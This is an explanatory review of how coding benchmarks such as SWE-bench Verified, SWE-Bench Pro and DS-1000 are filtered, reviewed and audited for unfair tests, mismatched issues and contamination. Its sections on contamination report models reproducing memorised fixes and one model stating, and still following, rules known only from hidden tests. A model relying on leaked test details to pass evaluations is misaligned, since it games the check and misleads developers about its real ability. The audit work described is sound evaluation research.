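*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) combined most of these checks in one of the largest automated pipelines. The pipeline produces tasks in 20 programming languages, and no person reviews them individually. The tasks are for training coding agents, but the method is the same as for a benchmark.

| Stage | Pull requests left | Repositories left |
|---|---|---|
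| Collected from GitHub | 29,511,758 | 145,306 |
| Contains tests | 8,593,722 | 101,958 |
| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 | 50,797 |
| Repository is active enough | 583,809 | 21,692 |
| Environment works and a test goes from failing to passing | 41,349 | 4,006 |
| Issue is clear enough | 33,049 | 3,701 |
| Same results in three runs | 32,079 | 3,617 |

The activity filter saves computation. In Python, Java and Go, for example, a repository needs at least 25 stars (users' bookmarks) and 15 closed issues. For the common languages, the filter keeps about 20% of the repositories but about 80% of the tasks.

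A language model agent then installs each remaining repository. It reads the documentation, tries commands and corrects them when they fail. It does this once, on a recent version of the repository, and the pipeline reuses the commands for all of that repository's tasks. For languages such as C++, the commands must also rebuild the program after each patch, or the tests would run the old version. A program, also written by a model, extracts each test's result from the output.

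Only 7% of the pull requests pass the environment and test stage, but most of the others probably don't fail because they are flawed. The agent gets one attempt per repository and succeeds on about 20% of them. In a trial on 103 repositories with known correct installations, the best version of the agent succeeded 27% of the time with one attempt and 63% with ten. More attempts would therefore have kept many of the lost candidates.

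The clarity filter is the only stage that depends on judgment. Three language models rate each issue, and the pipeline keeps it only if all three rate it clear enough to work from. Badertdinov and colleagues tested different versions of the filter on 1,699 SWE-bench issues that people had already rated. With the prompt they chose, which also shows the model the fix and the tests, 83% of the issues that one model flagged were underspecified, but it flagged only 10% of all underspecified issues. If 40 of 100 issues were underspecified, a filter with these rates would remove 4 of them and 1 clear issue, leaving 36 underspecified issues among the remaining 95.

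Another prompt found 40% of the underspecified issues, but only 66% of the issues it flagged were actually underspecified. Badertdinov and colleagues preferred the prompt with fewer false alarms. Three models should find more underspecified issues than one if a single objection is enough to remove an issue. But when the researchers tested a consensus of three models with an older prompt, the share found fell from 22% to 6%, perhaps because all three had to object. It is therefore unclear how many underspecified issues the full filter finds.

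Flawed tasks remain. The researchers ran seven models on 300 of the tasks and found tests that required names missing from the instruction, and instructions that relied on web pages the model might not be able to open. They then had a language model label every task as clean or as having a particular problem. In a sample matched for language and size of the fix, Gemini solved 34% of the clean tasks within three attempts, but only 4% of the others. The tasks with problems stay in the dataset with their labels, so users can decide which to leave out.

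### Why a passing reference solution doesn't prove an item fair

The tests and the reference solution usually come from the same author, so the reference solution passes even when the tests are overspecified. In one Terminal-Bench task, for example, the tests required a database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, a requirement missing from the instruction. Buchanan and colleagues found mismatches between instruction and tests in 16 of the 28 defective tasks, more than any other kind of defect.

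In *SETA*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) traced such a mismatch in detail. SETA generates command-line tasks for training, and a language model writes each task's instruction, tests and reference solution. Each task must pass two checks: no test may pass before the agent acts, and all tests must pass after the reference solution runs.

One task that passed both checks asks for a script that compresses a set of project folders and writes a report in JSON, a format that stores data under named keys. The instruction lists what the report should contain, such as the number of projects successfully archived, but doesn't give the names of the keys. The tests require exact names and values. GPT-5.4 attempted the task five times and made different, equally reasonable choices each time it had to guess:

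| Part of the report | Required by the tests | Used in all five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects archived | `archived_successfully` | `successfully_archived` |
| Number skipped as too large | `skipped_oversized` | `skipped` |
| Status of an archive | `ok` | `success` or `archived` |
| Name of an archive | `cli-tool.zip` | `cli-tool` |

All five attempts failed the same two tests and passed most of the others. The reference solution passed because the model that wrote it had used the same four strings in both the solution and the tests.

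Shen and colleagues first had the model that wrote each task check the instruction for ambiguity. This consistently failed because the model treated its own choices as obvious. They then used a separate model that hadn't seen the task being written. It reads the instruction, the tests and the records of failed attempts, and judges whether the task is too hard or badly designed. It rejected 94 tasks, about 2%. However, it examines only tasks that every attempt failed, so an unfair task stays in the set if one attempt happens to guess the right names.

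### Separating the test writer from the reviewer

In *BACKENDFORGE*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to keep hidden requirements out of their benchmark from the start. In each of the 56 tasks, a model must build a backend service, the part of an application that stores data and answers requests from other programs. The model gets a written specification and a contract that lists every permitted request and the form of the response.

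A test-writing agent drafts the tests from these two documents before any reference solution exists, so it can't copy a solution's quirks. A separate review agent rejects tests that the documents don't support. This process produced 7,250 tests, and a third agent then wrote the reference solutions.

The test-writing agent next looks for gaps by proposing harder tests and running them on the reference solution. If the reference solution passes a new test, the pipeline discards the test. If the solution fails, either it has a bug or the test is unfair, and the review agent decides which. The review agent may not use the reference solution or common programming practice as evidence. Suppose a test tries to delete a record that doesn't exist and expects the error code 404. Some services return 404, but others return 204, which signals success. If neither document specifies the code, the review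 agent must reject the test.

When the review agent approves a test, the third agent repairs the reference solution without changing the test or the documents. The test enters the benchmark only if the repaired solution passes it and all earlier tests. The review agent rejected 113 tests in this phase, and 640 entered the benchmark. Adding these tests lowered GPT-5.5's success rate from 55% to 29%.

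The procedure still has limitations. The pipeline discards new tests that the reference solution passes, so it adds no tests for behavior that the reference solution gets right but other solutions may get wrong. The review agent is also a language model, and may misread a document in the same way as the test writer. The agent's task is also easier than it would be in SWE-bench, because Guo and colleagues wrote their documents to state all the required behavior, while most GitHub issues omit some of it.

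## Removing items that do not test coding

An item can pass every automatic check and still barely test the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure. To find such items, builders first apply simple rules about an item's origin, such as how many votes a question received, and then usually read the remaining items.

### What makes an item irrelevant

Whether an item is relevant depends on the skill a benchmark tests. *LongCodeBench* (2025) turns GitHub issues into multiple-choice questions about large codebases. Its selection prompt excludes general programming questions, which a model could answer without reading the code, and issues that required a code change. SWE-bench, by contrast, keeps only issues that required a code change.

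Some items depend on material that the model doesn't receive. *SoTaNa* (2023) tested a programming assistant on Stack Overflow questions in which a placeholder had replaced long code snippets and images. It dropped 86 of the 506 questions because the replacements made them incomprehensible. *CORE-Bench* (2026), a code search benchmark, discarded 105 of 1,615 items from an earlier benchmark as meaningless. One contained only a reference to an issue.

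Requests for opinions, such as which framework to learn first, have no answer that a test could check. Requests for explanations may belong in a benchmark, depending on what it is meant to measure. *DS-1000* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022) is meant to contain data-science problems that a model solves by writing code, so it excludes more than half of the candidate questions because the person asking wanted an explanation or general information. *InfiBench* (Li, Geng and colleagues) is meant to measure how well models answer programmers' questions of all kinds, and 27% of its items are knowledge questions.

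Finally, an item's tests may check a different problem from the one its instruction describes. In dvc-4872, an item from the training set SWE-Gym, the pull request fixes issue 4504 but was accidentally linked to issue 4796 on GitHub. The instruction therefore describes issue 4796 while the tests check the fix for issue 4504, so a model that solves the problem in the instruction will fail.

### Rules for programmers' questions

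Stack Overflow users vote on questions and answers and tag each question by topic, and the asker can accept one answer. Benchmark builders use these signals as ready-made evidence of quality. The table compares the rules of *DS-1000*, *InfiBench* and *StackEval* (Shah, Genc and Araci, 2024). *StackEval* also drew on related sites such as Ask Ubuntu.

| | DS-1000 | InfiBench | StackEval |
|---|---|---|---|
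| Votes and answers | At least 1 vote and an accepted answer | At least 3 upvoted answers and an accepted one | At least 1 upvote, and an accepted answer with at least 1 upvote |
| Views | At least 1,000 | The older the question, the more it needs | No rule |
| Use of tags | To choose questions on seven Python libraries | To identify languages and leave out six, such as SQL and Markdown | To match the mix of languages to their popularity |
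| Other exclusions | Duplicates | Questions with faulty grading criteria | Images, links, and texts over 16,000 characters |
| Human review | Annotators score each question | Five experts select and rewrite questions | Check of clarity, relevance and accuracy |
| Questions kept | 451 | 234 | 925 |

Lai and colleagues scored a random pool of 4,500 questions that had met the first rules. They preferred questions that were useful in practice, clearly described, hard for models and possible to grade, and that included example inputs and outputs. They rewrote questions that relied on a figure instead of dropping them. The 451 questions and modified versions of them make up the benchmark's 1,000 problems, which took five people about 1,200 hours to build.

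Li and colleagues started with all 23.54 million questions on Stack Overflow. The rule on answers reduced these to 1.09 million, and the rule on views reduced them to 17,402. Sorting by tag left 13,854 questions in 18 languages. Li and colleagues sampled 702 of these for the experts, who chose 270 and wrote grading criteria for them. They then tested the questions on over 30 models and removed those whose criteria turned out to be faulty. They also removed all questions in Kotlin, Swift and VBA because too few remained in these languages, which left 234 questions in total.

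An accepted answer is weaker evidence than it may seem. Under InfiBench's criteria, the accepted answers score 52.9%, while GPT-4 scores 70.6%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that memorizing Stack Overflow doesn't help much, since the experts had reworded the questions. But the low score also means that many accepted answers are incomplete or that some criteria are too narrow. More than half of the criteria are based on keywords. For one question about the PHP framework Laravel, a response earns half a point for "override" and half for "dumper" or "dump", so a good answer that uses different words could score zero.

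The rules also favor popular questions, whose answers are the most likely to be in a model's training data. Lai and colleagues showed the effect of this with 20 problems from a set of NumPy exercises whose solutions appear several thousand times on GitHub. OpenAI's Codex solved 72.5% of the original problems, 50.8% after the wording was changed, and 23.6% after the task itself was changed, such as finding the smallest value instead of the largest. The changes didn't make the problems harder for people. More than half of DS-1000's problems are modified versions for this reason.

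Shah and colleagues acknowledge that votes and moderation also affect which questions appear in their own benchmark. Stack Overflow's moderators remove subjective and exploratory questions, so those that remain are mostly practical and specific, and its users give more attention to mainstream technologies. *RubberDuckBench* (2026) adds that Stack Overflow questions are typically about a language in general and seldom require reasoning about a particular project's code. Its own 15 questions come from comments that developers attached to specific lines of a project's code.

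### Rules for repository changes

SWE-bench includes only pull requests that resolve an issue and change tests. These rules also filter for relevance, because a linked issue is evidence that somebody wanted the change. Jimenez and colleagues apply both rules by matching text. Their program searches the title, description and commit messages of a pull request for an issue number that follows a word such as "fixes" or "closes". It counts a file as a test file if its path contains a word such as "test".

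This is fast, but the program doesn't check whether the code change and the issue are about the same thing. It can also miss links. If a developer writes "fixes #101, #102", only the first number follows a keyword, so the second issue may be left out of the instruction.

The rules also change the mix of projects, because some projects link issues and write tests more consistently than others, and some are easier to install. Django supplied 18% of the pull requests that Jimenez and colleagues collected but 37% of the final items. Matplotlib supplied almost as many pull requests as Django but only 8% of the final items.

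In the much larger pool of SWE-rebench V2, fewer than one in ten of the pull requests with tests also had a linked issue. Badertdinov and colleagues released more than 120,000 additional training tasks built from pull requests without one. A language model wrote each instruction from the pull request's description and code change. Instructions written this way can give away the solution, so the researchers added a step to detect and remove suspicious cases.

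### When the pull request and the issue don't match

In *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) read the issue, the pull request and the surrounding discussions for all 500 items in SWE-bench Verified. They found a mismatch between the issue and the pull request in 68 items (13.6%). They sorted the mismatches into five patterns, and some items fit more than one.

| Pattern | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
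| The fix was incomplete or introduced a new bug | 30 | sympy-13852: the fix caused random test failures |
| The pull request does more than the issue requests | 22 | sphinx-10614: it closes three issues, but the instruction describes one |
| Later discussion added to or changed the issue | 18 | sympy-20916: the reporter supplied essential code only when a maintainer asked |
| The pull request completes or corrects an earlier one | 3 | django-12125: the old code already contains part of the fix |
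| A test requires exact text that the issue doesn't give | 1 | astropy-13033: only one wording of an error message passes |

A mismatch doesn't always make an item unfair. If an earlier pull request fixed part of the problem, the model has less to do, but the tests may still be sound. An incomplete fix is harmful only if the tests require solutions to repeat its mistakes or let other incomplete fixes pass.

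On the other hand, the count for exact text looks too low. The test for django-16667 that accepts only "0-0-0" appears to fit the definition, but the group contains only the astropy item. Aggarwal and Hu's model judges, who looked for overspecified tests of every kind, flagged 117 items. The 13.6% is therefore an estimate of only one family of defects that make items unfair.

Mismatched items are harder for models. Of the 34 items that none of 131 leaderboard systems had solved, 14 (41%) were mismatched, compared with 6% of the items that more than 100 systems had solved. Removing all 68 mismatched items raised the average score by 2.8 percentage points, which implies that the average system's solve rate is about 20 points lower on mismatched items than on the others.

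The removal also changed the rank of 84 systems, mostly by one or two places. Scores on this leaderboard are so close that removing 68 sound items would probably have reordered many systems too.

### How accurately PAIChecker finds mismatches

Wang and colleagues found the 68 items by hand, then built PAIChecker to do the same work automatically. It compares the written descriptions first, because developers' descriptions of a change are easier to compare with an issue than the code itself. Three language model agents work in parallel:

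- one looks for details that people added or changed in the issue's discussion
- one compares the scope of the issue with that of the pull request and its tests
- one searches GitHub for earlier and later pull requests on the same issue

A coordinating agent then discards labels that the evidence doesn't support, and can report a mismatch outside the five patterns. Finally, another agent reads the code and removes the remaining false alarms. For example, a pull request may list three issues that turn out to be duplicates.

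Wang and colleagues tested PAIChecker on two other hand-labeled datasets. On SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks, of which 44% were mismatched, PAIChecker with Gemini 3.1 Pro classified 92.1% correctly, compared with 83.6% for a simpler agent using the same model. With Qwen 3.5 Plus, PAIChecker's accuracy fell to 80.6%, and it missed more than a third of the mismatches.

On the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, the best version of the tool used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and classified 91.7% of tasks correctly. Labeling every task as matched would have been 75.7% accurate, so the error counts are more informative than overall accuracy. The tool found 67 of the 73 mismatched tasks and wrongly flagged 19 of the other 227. Removing every flagged task would leave 214 tasks, 6 of them mismatched.

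False alarms are a bigger problem when mismatches are rarer. If its error rates were the same on SWE-bench Verified, the tool would flag about 62 of the 68 mismatched items and 36 sound ones, so more than a third of the flagged items would be sound.

The share of tasks with defective fixes was similar in all three datasets, at 6% to 8%, although developers had reviewed only SWE-bench Verified. Vague issues and tests that require unstated text were less common in SWE-bench Verified than in the other two. Wang and colleagues suggest that defective fixes are harder to spot from the task alone. The evidence is often in a later pull request.

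### What SWE-bench Verified still covers

Brand and Denain examined the 500 items that passed all the filters. Nearly half come from Django, and the five largest of the 12 projects supply over 80%. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. They cite Amazon's count that 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% are refactorings.

Most of the tasks are also small. Annotators expected an experienced engineer who knows the project to fix 39% of them in under 15 minutes and another 52% within an hour. They expected only three tasks to take more than four hours. These estimates may be too low, because when the research organization METR had engineers fix four of the tasks rated under 15 minutes, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Still, the code changes are short, averaging 5 lines for tasks rated under 15 minutes and 14 for those rated 15 minutes to an hour.

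Brand and Denain attribute this mix to the filters. A merged pull request that comes with tests is more likely to be a small, isolated bug fix than a redesign. Human reviewers then removed vague issues, including some that a developer could have solved with more context. Engineers often work from vague requests and rely on their experience to fill in the rest, and the benchmark gives little evidence of how well models do this.

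Builders also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Some issues include a suggested fix, which other researchers have called a "solution leak". Brand and Denain object that many projects ask for suggested fixes in their issue templates, so removing these items would make the benchmark less realistic. But *CORE-Bench* tests whether a system can find the relevant code, so it removed 61 items that gave away the answer.

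### Clean items or representative ones

One reply to these criticisms is that a narrow, clean benchmark is better than a broad, noisy one because its scores have a definite meaning. Brand and Denain partly agree. They argue that a very high score on SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium issues in Python projects without help, but would show little about system design.

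The reply is less convincing when people use the score to choose a model for broader work. Suppose half of a company's requests are clear and half are vague. Model A completes 90% of the clear ones and 50% of the vague ones, or 70% overall. Model B completes 85% and 65%, or 75% overall. A clean benchmark of clear requests puts A ahead, 90% to 85%. A broad benchmark with the company's mix of requests, but with a fifth of its items impossible to pass, gives A 56% and B 60%. Both scores are at least 14 points too low, but they correctly put B ahead for this company.

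Noise in real benchmarks rarely affects all models equally, since some models have memorized details that unfair tests require. A narrow selection of questions distorts rankings less when the same models do well on every type of question. This is mostly true in Shah and colleagues' data, where correlations between models' scores on different types of question range from 0.91 to 1.00. However, all those questions come from similar sites and passed the same filters.

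Meta trained versions of its Code Llama models on additional Python code. Li and colleagues found that this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on HumanEval from 33.5% to 38.4% but lowered its score on InfiBench from 37.6% to 32.9%. The 34-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. A developer who looked only at HumanEval, the narrower benchmark, would have wrongly concluded that the extra training improved the models' coding in general.

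A compromise is to use several clean benchmarks that cover different work. Michael Geden, a data scientist at Stack Overflow, recommends this in *Who watches the watchers?* (2025) because it is less sensitive to overfitting, in which developers tune a model to one test without making it more useful. The benchmarks have to differ in substance. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) warns that a label such as "feature implementation" reveals little about how a change is spread across a project or how it relates to the existing code. Benchmarks built only from merged fixes also have no items that test whether a model can recognize that a reported bug is a misunderstanding and leave the code alone.

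## Review by professional developers

A program can confirm that a reference solution passes its tests, but deciding whether a different good solution would also pass takes someone who can read the issue and the code. OpenAI has hired software engineers to do this on a large scale three times. In 2024 they selected the items for SWE-bench Verified and found problems in 68% of the candidate items they reviewed. In an audit published in February 2026, they examined the Verified items that a strong model kept failing and found problems in 59%. In another published that July, they examined SWE-Bench Pro and found problems in about 30% of items. Each review covered a different kind of sample, so the falling percentages don't show that benchmarks are getting better.

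### How developers selected SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI drew 1,699 items at random from SWE-bench and recruited 93 developers with Python experience. Its engineers first labeled 50 items carefully and used them to test applicants. The developers didn't need to know the projects in advance but had time to get familiar with each one. Three developers rated each item separately.

Under OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, the developers imagined an experienced engineer who has the issue text and all the code but can't ask anyone for clarification. They could not read the discussion below the issue or open its links, because the model doesn't get those either. They then rated the issue text and the tests on two scales:

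| Rating | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear what a solution must do | All possible solutions pass |
| 1 | Some gaps, but a sensible interpretation exists | Most correct solutions pass, but unusual ones may fail |
| 2 | Vague, with room for ambiguity | Some perfectly reasonable solutions may fail |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow, too broad or aimed at something other than the issue |

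The developers had to justify each rating in at least 100 characters. They also estimated how long the fix would take and could report any other major problem. Under the any-flag rule, OpenAI removed an item if at least one developer gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or reported another major problem.

One item that passed easily comes from the mathematics library SymPy. The issue is that a function crashes on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)", and the test checks that the function handles this exact text. In OpenAI's example, a developer rated the item 0 on both scales.

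The scikit-learn item whose test requires an exact deprecation warning is the instructions' example of a 2 for issue text and a 3 for tests. The project's developers decided to retire the ignored option rather than make the obvious repair, which is to have the function obey it.

At least one developer gave a severe rating to the issue text of 38.3% of the items and to the tests of 61.1%. Filtering for these and other major problems removed 68.3% of the sample. Since the first two shares add up to 99.4%, at least 31.1% of the items had both flags, so at least four out of five items with an unclear issue also had unfair tests. The two flags often reflect the same problem, because when an issue doesn't specify the expected behavior, almost any exact test will require something unstated.

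About 540 items remained. To reduce the set to 500, OpenAI kept as many items as possible that would take more than an hour and chose the rest at random.

### How much the developers agreed

OpenAI acknowledged that its rule was probably "overzealous" and published the individual ratings, so others could check how often the developers had disagreed. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) calculated Krippendorff's alpha from these ratings, a measure that is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. It was 0.24 for issue text and 0.41 for tests, and researchers usually want at least 0.67 before they rely on labels. Many removed items must therefore have been criticised by only one or two of their three reviewers, and another group of developers would have selected a noticeably different set.

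Oliva and colleagues had tried to build a similar benchmark. Seven researchers spent seven weeks and about 882 hours rating 840 items from SWE-Gym with OpenAI's scales, with two people rating each item. They met every week to settle disagreements, but their agreement never reached the usual minimum. Agreement on the tests was highest in the first week, when many items came from a project the team had already discussed at length, and lowest, slightly below chance, in a week with many items from SQLGlot, which none of them knew well.

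This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from unfamiliarity with the project. Someone who works on a project knows which error type it normally raises and which names its developers would choose, so they can tell an unfair requirement from an obvious one. Oliva and colleagues conclude that large-scale review is impractical without people who contribute to each project. They estimate that OpenAI's developers spent about 2,265 hours, or 27 minutes per rating. Their own raters needed 20 to 40 minutes per item, plus up to two hours whenever they switched to a new project.

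### Fairer or only easier

OpenAI's GPT-4o, using the open-source scaffold Agentless, resolved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. The score may have risen because the developers removed unfair items or simply because they removed hard ones.

OpenAI compared scores among items with similar time estimates to check whether scores were higher on Verified only because it had a larger share of quick fixes. If so, the average would rise but scores within each time band would stay the same. OpenAI saw roughly this pattern in SWE-bench Lite, whose builders had chosen easier items. In Verified, scores also rose within individual time bands, most clearly for fixes estimated to take under 15 minutes and from 15 minutes to an hour, the two bands with the most items.

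The share of items estimated to take less than an hour also rose, from 77.8% in the original sample to 91% in Verified. If GPT-4o had solved none of the longer items, its 16% score would mean it had solved 20.6% of the shorter ones, and raising their share to 91% would lift its score to 18.7%. The effect would be smaller if it had solved some of the longer items, so the shift from long to short items explains at most 2.7 of the 17.2 points. The rest must come from fairer items or from easier ones within the under-an-hour group.

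OpenAI's comparison can't fully separate these two explanations. Fixes that take 20 minutes and 55 minutes fall into the same band, and reviewers may have rejected more of the 55-minute ones. The estimates for the whole sample make this plausible. About 377 of the 1,699 items had estimates of more than an hour, and Verified contains 45 of them, or 12%. Of the shorter items, about 37% survived the review. When a change is larger, there are more details that can be missing from the issue or wrong in the tests, but there is also more for a reviewer to misunderstand. The filter made the benchmark both fairer and easier, and only some of the long items were lost because of actual defects.

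Many of the removed items could also be passed. GPT-4o resolved 16% of items overall, so if its 33.2% rate held for all the items that were kept, it must have resolved about 8% of the removed ones. A severe rating therefore often marked an item on which a good solution might fail, but GPT-4o's solutions sometimes passed.

### The audit of Verified in February 2026

Epoch AI now labels Verified "Flawed", but for more than a year researchers treated the three ratings as good evidence that the benchmark was sound. In June 2025, Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, were confident that only 5% to 10% of the items were flawed, mainly because three people had checked each one.

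OpenAI looked at the benchmark again because progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it was unclear whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the items. OpenAI selected the 138 items that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

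They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 items, or 59.4%:

- In 49 items (35.5%), the tests required a particular implementation. OpenAI called these tests "narrow". The pylint item whose tests import a function that the issue never mentions is one of them.
- In 26 items (18.8%), the tests checked functions that the issue didn't request, as in the SymPy item whose pull request fixed three issues at once. OpenAI called these tests "wide".
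- The other 7 items (5.1%) had various other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited items, though people sometimes quote it for all of Verified. If the same rate held for the 362 items outside the audit, about 215 of them would also have tests or instructions that make them extremely difficult or impossible, yet o3 solves these items consistently. Flaws are concentrated among failures, so the rate for the 138 items is much higher than for the whole benchmark. The audit establishes that at least 82 of the 500 items, or 16.4%, are flawed. If 5% of the 362 unaudited items were also flawed, the total would be 20%.

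Even the minimum is well above the earlier estimate of 5% to 10%, and it suggests that the benchmark was nearly saturated. If no model could pass any of the 82 items, a perfect model would score 83.6%, and a score of 80.9% would be 97% of the maximum. Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, an interview with two members of the OpenAI teams involved, notes that the creators of the original SWE-bench put the ceiling higher, at 87% to 95%. Olivia Watkins, a researcher at OpenAI, found the true ceiling hard to guess but thought it quite possible that models would already have reached it without contamination.

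### Why three reviewers had missed the flaws

The developers in the 2024 review had instructions to check carefully for tests that depend on a new function name, variable name or error message, which were described as the most common problem. The pylint item has this flaw, but none of its three reviewers gave it a severe rating.

Watkins told Latent Space that a flaw is much easier to find when the reviewer can compare the tests with a very capable agent's best attempt. A reviewer who has only the reference solution may notice nothing odd when a test imports `get_annotation`, because the solution defines a function with that name. The problem is obvious when a sound attempt gives the function another name and crashes on the import. Such attempts were scarce in 2024 because GPT-4o failed two-thirds of even the selected items. Mia Glaese, who worked on the original selection, said that three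 reviews per item had been necessary and that "maybe we should have done more".

Starting from items that models fail may also make reviewers too severe. An engineer who knows that a strong model has repeatedly failed an item has reason to suspect that the item is flawed. The audit included no items that o3 solved consistently, so it doesn't show how often the same engineers would find fault with an ordinary item. The rejection rate also depends on how reviewers define an invalid item. Brand and Denain rejected only 35% of the unsolved items they read, and their stricter definition is probably the main reason.

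### Contamination helps most on unfair items

According to Latent Space, GPT-5.2 solved 31 almost impossible items, which led the team to read the model's reasoning and then look for contamination in other companies' models.

Some of the 31 successes may have been good guesses. The item whose tests require the parameter `edit_only` is better evidence of memory, because GPT-5.2 wrote that the parameter might have appeared around Django 4.1 or 4.2 and that hidden tests would check new behavior. But the model could have learned about the parameter from Django's public release notes without having seen SWE-bench, and keeping the benchmark's files out of the training data would not have prevented that.

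OpenAI next had GPT-5 question three models about every item in Verified. GPT-5 knew the issue, the reference solution and the tests, and had 15 turns to get a model to reveal what it remembered. A second model judged how much new information each answer contained, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away itself. All three models remembered some items in detail:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier django-11099, the item about line breaks in usernames. It produced details of the issue and the exact change to the pattern.
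- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment word for word from the code that the fix for an astropy item removed.
- GPT-5.2 received one phrase from a Django issue about logging in without a username and gave the exact condition that the fix had added.

These examples prove that the models were exposed to some items, but OpenAI does not report how many items each model remembered or how much this raised its score. Remembering the fix for the username item is unlikely to matter much, because the issue already suggests the solution and a capable model would solve it anyway. On an overspecified item, memory supplies a detail that nobody could work out, so a model that has seen the fix passes, while an equally capable model that hasn't seen it fails despite writing a sound solution.

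*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) shows this mechanism more clearly on a different benchmark, Terminal-Bench. Schaeffer and Räuker audited Kimi K3.1 Pro on the benchmark's command-line tasks. In 23.3% of attempts, the model's output presented rules that existed only in the hidden tests as part of its instructions. This never happened with its predecessor, Kimi K3. When the researchers changed a task to contradict such a rule, the newer model still followed the old rule.

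*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the experiment with one attempt per task and a language model as judge. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3 on 1. One task was to harmonize a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the task mentions none. Vocal ranges are partly a matter of convention, so this match alone might reflect musical knowledge. Such knowledge is a weaker explanation when a model keeps following a rule after its instructions contradict it.

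Estimates of the effect on scores are less certain. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) counted an item as contaminated if the model completed distinctive snippets of the project's code often enough to suggest that it had trained on the project, and if the fix was still in the project's code at the end of the model's training period. Removing these items lowered the resolve rates of the top ten submissions on Verified's one-to-four-hour items by more than 20% of their original value. The loss was about 40% for systems from 2023 but 5% for those from 2025.

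Verified has only about 42 items in that time band, so a few items can change the result a lot. The remaining items may also be unusual, because an old fix counts as absent mainly when the project has since removed or rewritten it. Projects often rewrite incomplete fixes, and incomplete fixes can make items unfair, so part of the drop may reflect bad items rather than lost memory. The small effect for newer systems is compatible with OpenAI's findings if these systems solve most sound items without memory and need it mainly for the flawed ones.

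*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for Verified and up to 53% for files outside it. The gap suggests contamination, but the 53% figure shows how often a model can get a path right without help from the benchmark.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic kept using the benchmark. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), the release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual set for signs of memorization and excluding the flagged problems from the headline scores. This reduces the advantage models gain from memorization, but if two companies exclude different problems, their scores are no longer based on the same set of problems.

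### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026

SWE-Bench Pro seemed to solve both problems. Its tasks are longer, and its instructions add human-written requirements to the original issue. OpenAI tested it for contamination in February and found fewer and milder cases, with no model reproducing a complete reference solution. Models also had plenty of room to improve on it. At launch, Scale AI, which built the benchmark, reported scores of 23.3% for GPT-5 and 23.1% for Claude Opus 4.1, while most top models scored above 70% on Verified.

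By the time OpenAI examined the 731 public tasks, the best score had reached 80.3%. An automatic filter first checked every task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. These 286 tasks then went through two separate reviews.

In one review, agents built on OpenAI's coding tool Codex investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and search the project, which helped them distinguish a truly missing requirement from one a solver could infer from nearby code. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In total, 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) were judged broken.

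In the other part of OpenAI's audit, five experienced engineers reviewed each task. They had to form an opinion from the instructions, tests and reference solution before seeing the automatic analysis. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two results. According to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, OpenAI published the audit on July 8, in the same week as its GPT-5.6 Sol model.

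Unlike the 59.4% from February, this estimate covers a whole benchmark, because the filter screened all 731 tasks. But nobody in the audit reviewed the 445 tasks the filter passed, and the estimate counts them all as sound. If 10% of them were broken, the engineers' total would rise from 249 to about 294, or 40% of the benchmark. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, later reviewed every task and repaired or removed 480, including many with faults only in the grading setup. At least 194 of the 480 must be tasks that OpenAI's filter had passed.

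The review could also have counted sound tasks as defective, because the engineers saw only tasks that the filter had already flagged, with no sound ones mixed in as a check. Five people who expect defects may agree on one that would cause a solver no trouble. In the later revision, engineers rejected some flags from a similar automatic audit.

OpenAI also compared the types of defect, and the engineers' judgments matched the categories from the agents' review in 74% of cases. This figure measures agreement on what was wrong with a task, not on whether it was broken at all. It is also weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because the engineers often chose several categories for one task. With four main categories, someone who picked two at random would include the agents' choice half the time.

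The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that let incomplete solutions pass. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Weak tests are harder to notice than unfair ones because the passes they produce look correct unless someone checks what the tests miss, whereas unfair tests produce failed attempts that an agent can investigate.

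### Changed names for the same defects

OpenAI changed its categories between the audits, which makes the results easy to misread. For example, it called tests "wide" if they required more than the issue did, although the word sounds lenient. In July it renamed this category to refer to the instruction rather than the tests.

| Defect | Where it belonged in 2024 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
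| Tests require an unstated detail of the solution | Severe rating for tests | Narrow tests | Overly strict tests |
| Tests check behavior that the instruction leaves out | Severe rating for tests, issue text or both | Wide tests | Underspecified prompts |
| Tests let incomplete solutions pass | Mostly "other major issues" | No separate category | Low-coverage tests |
| Instruction points to the wrong behavior | Severe rating for tests, issue text or both | No separate category | Misleading prompt |

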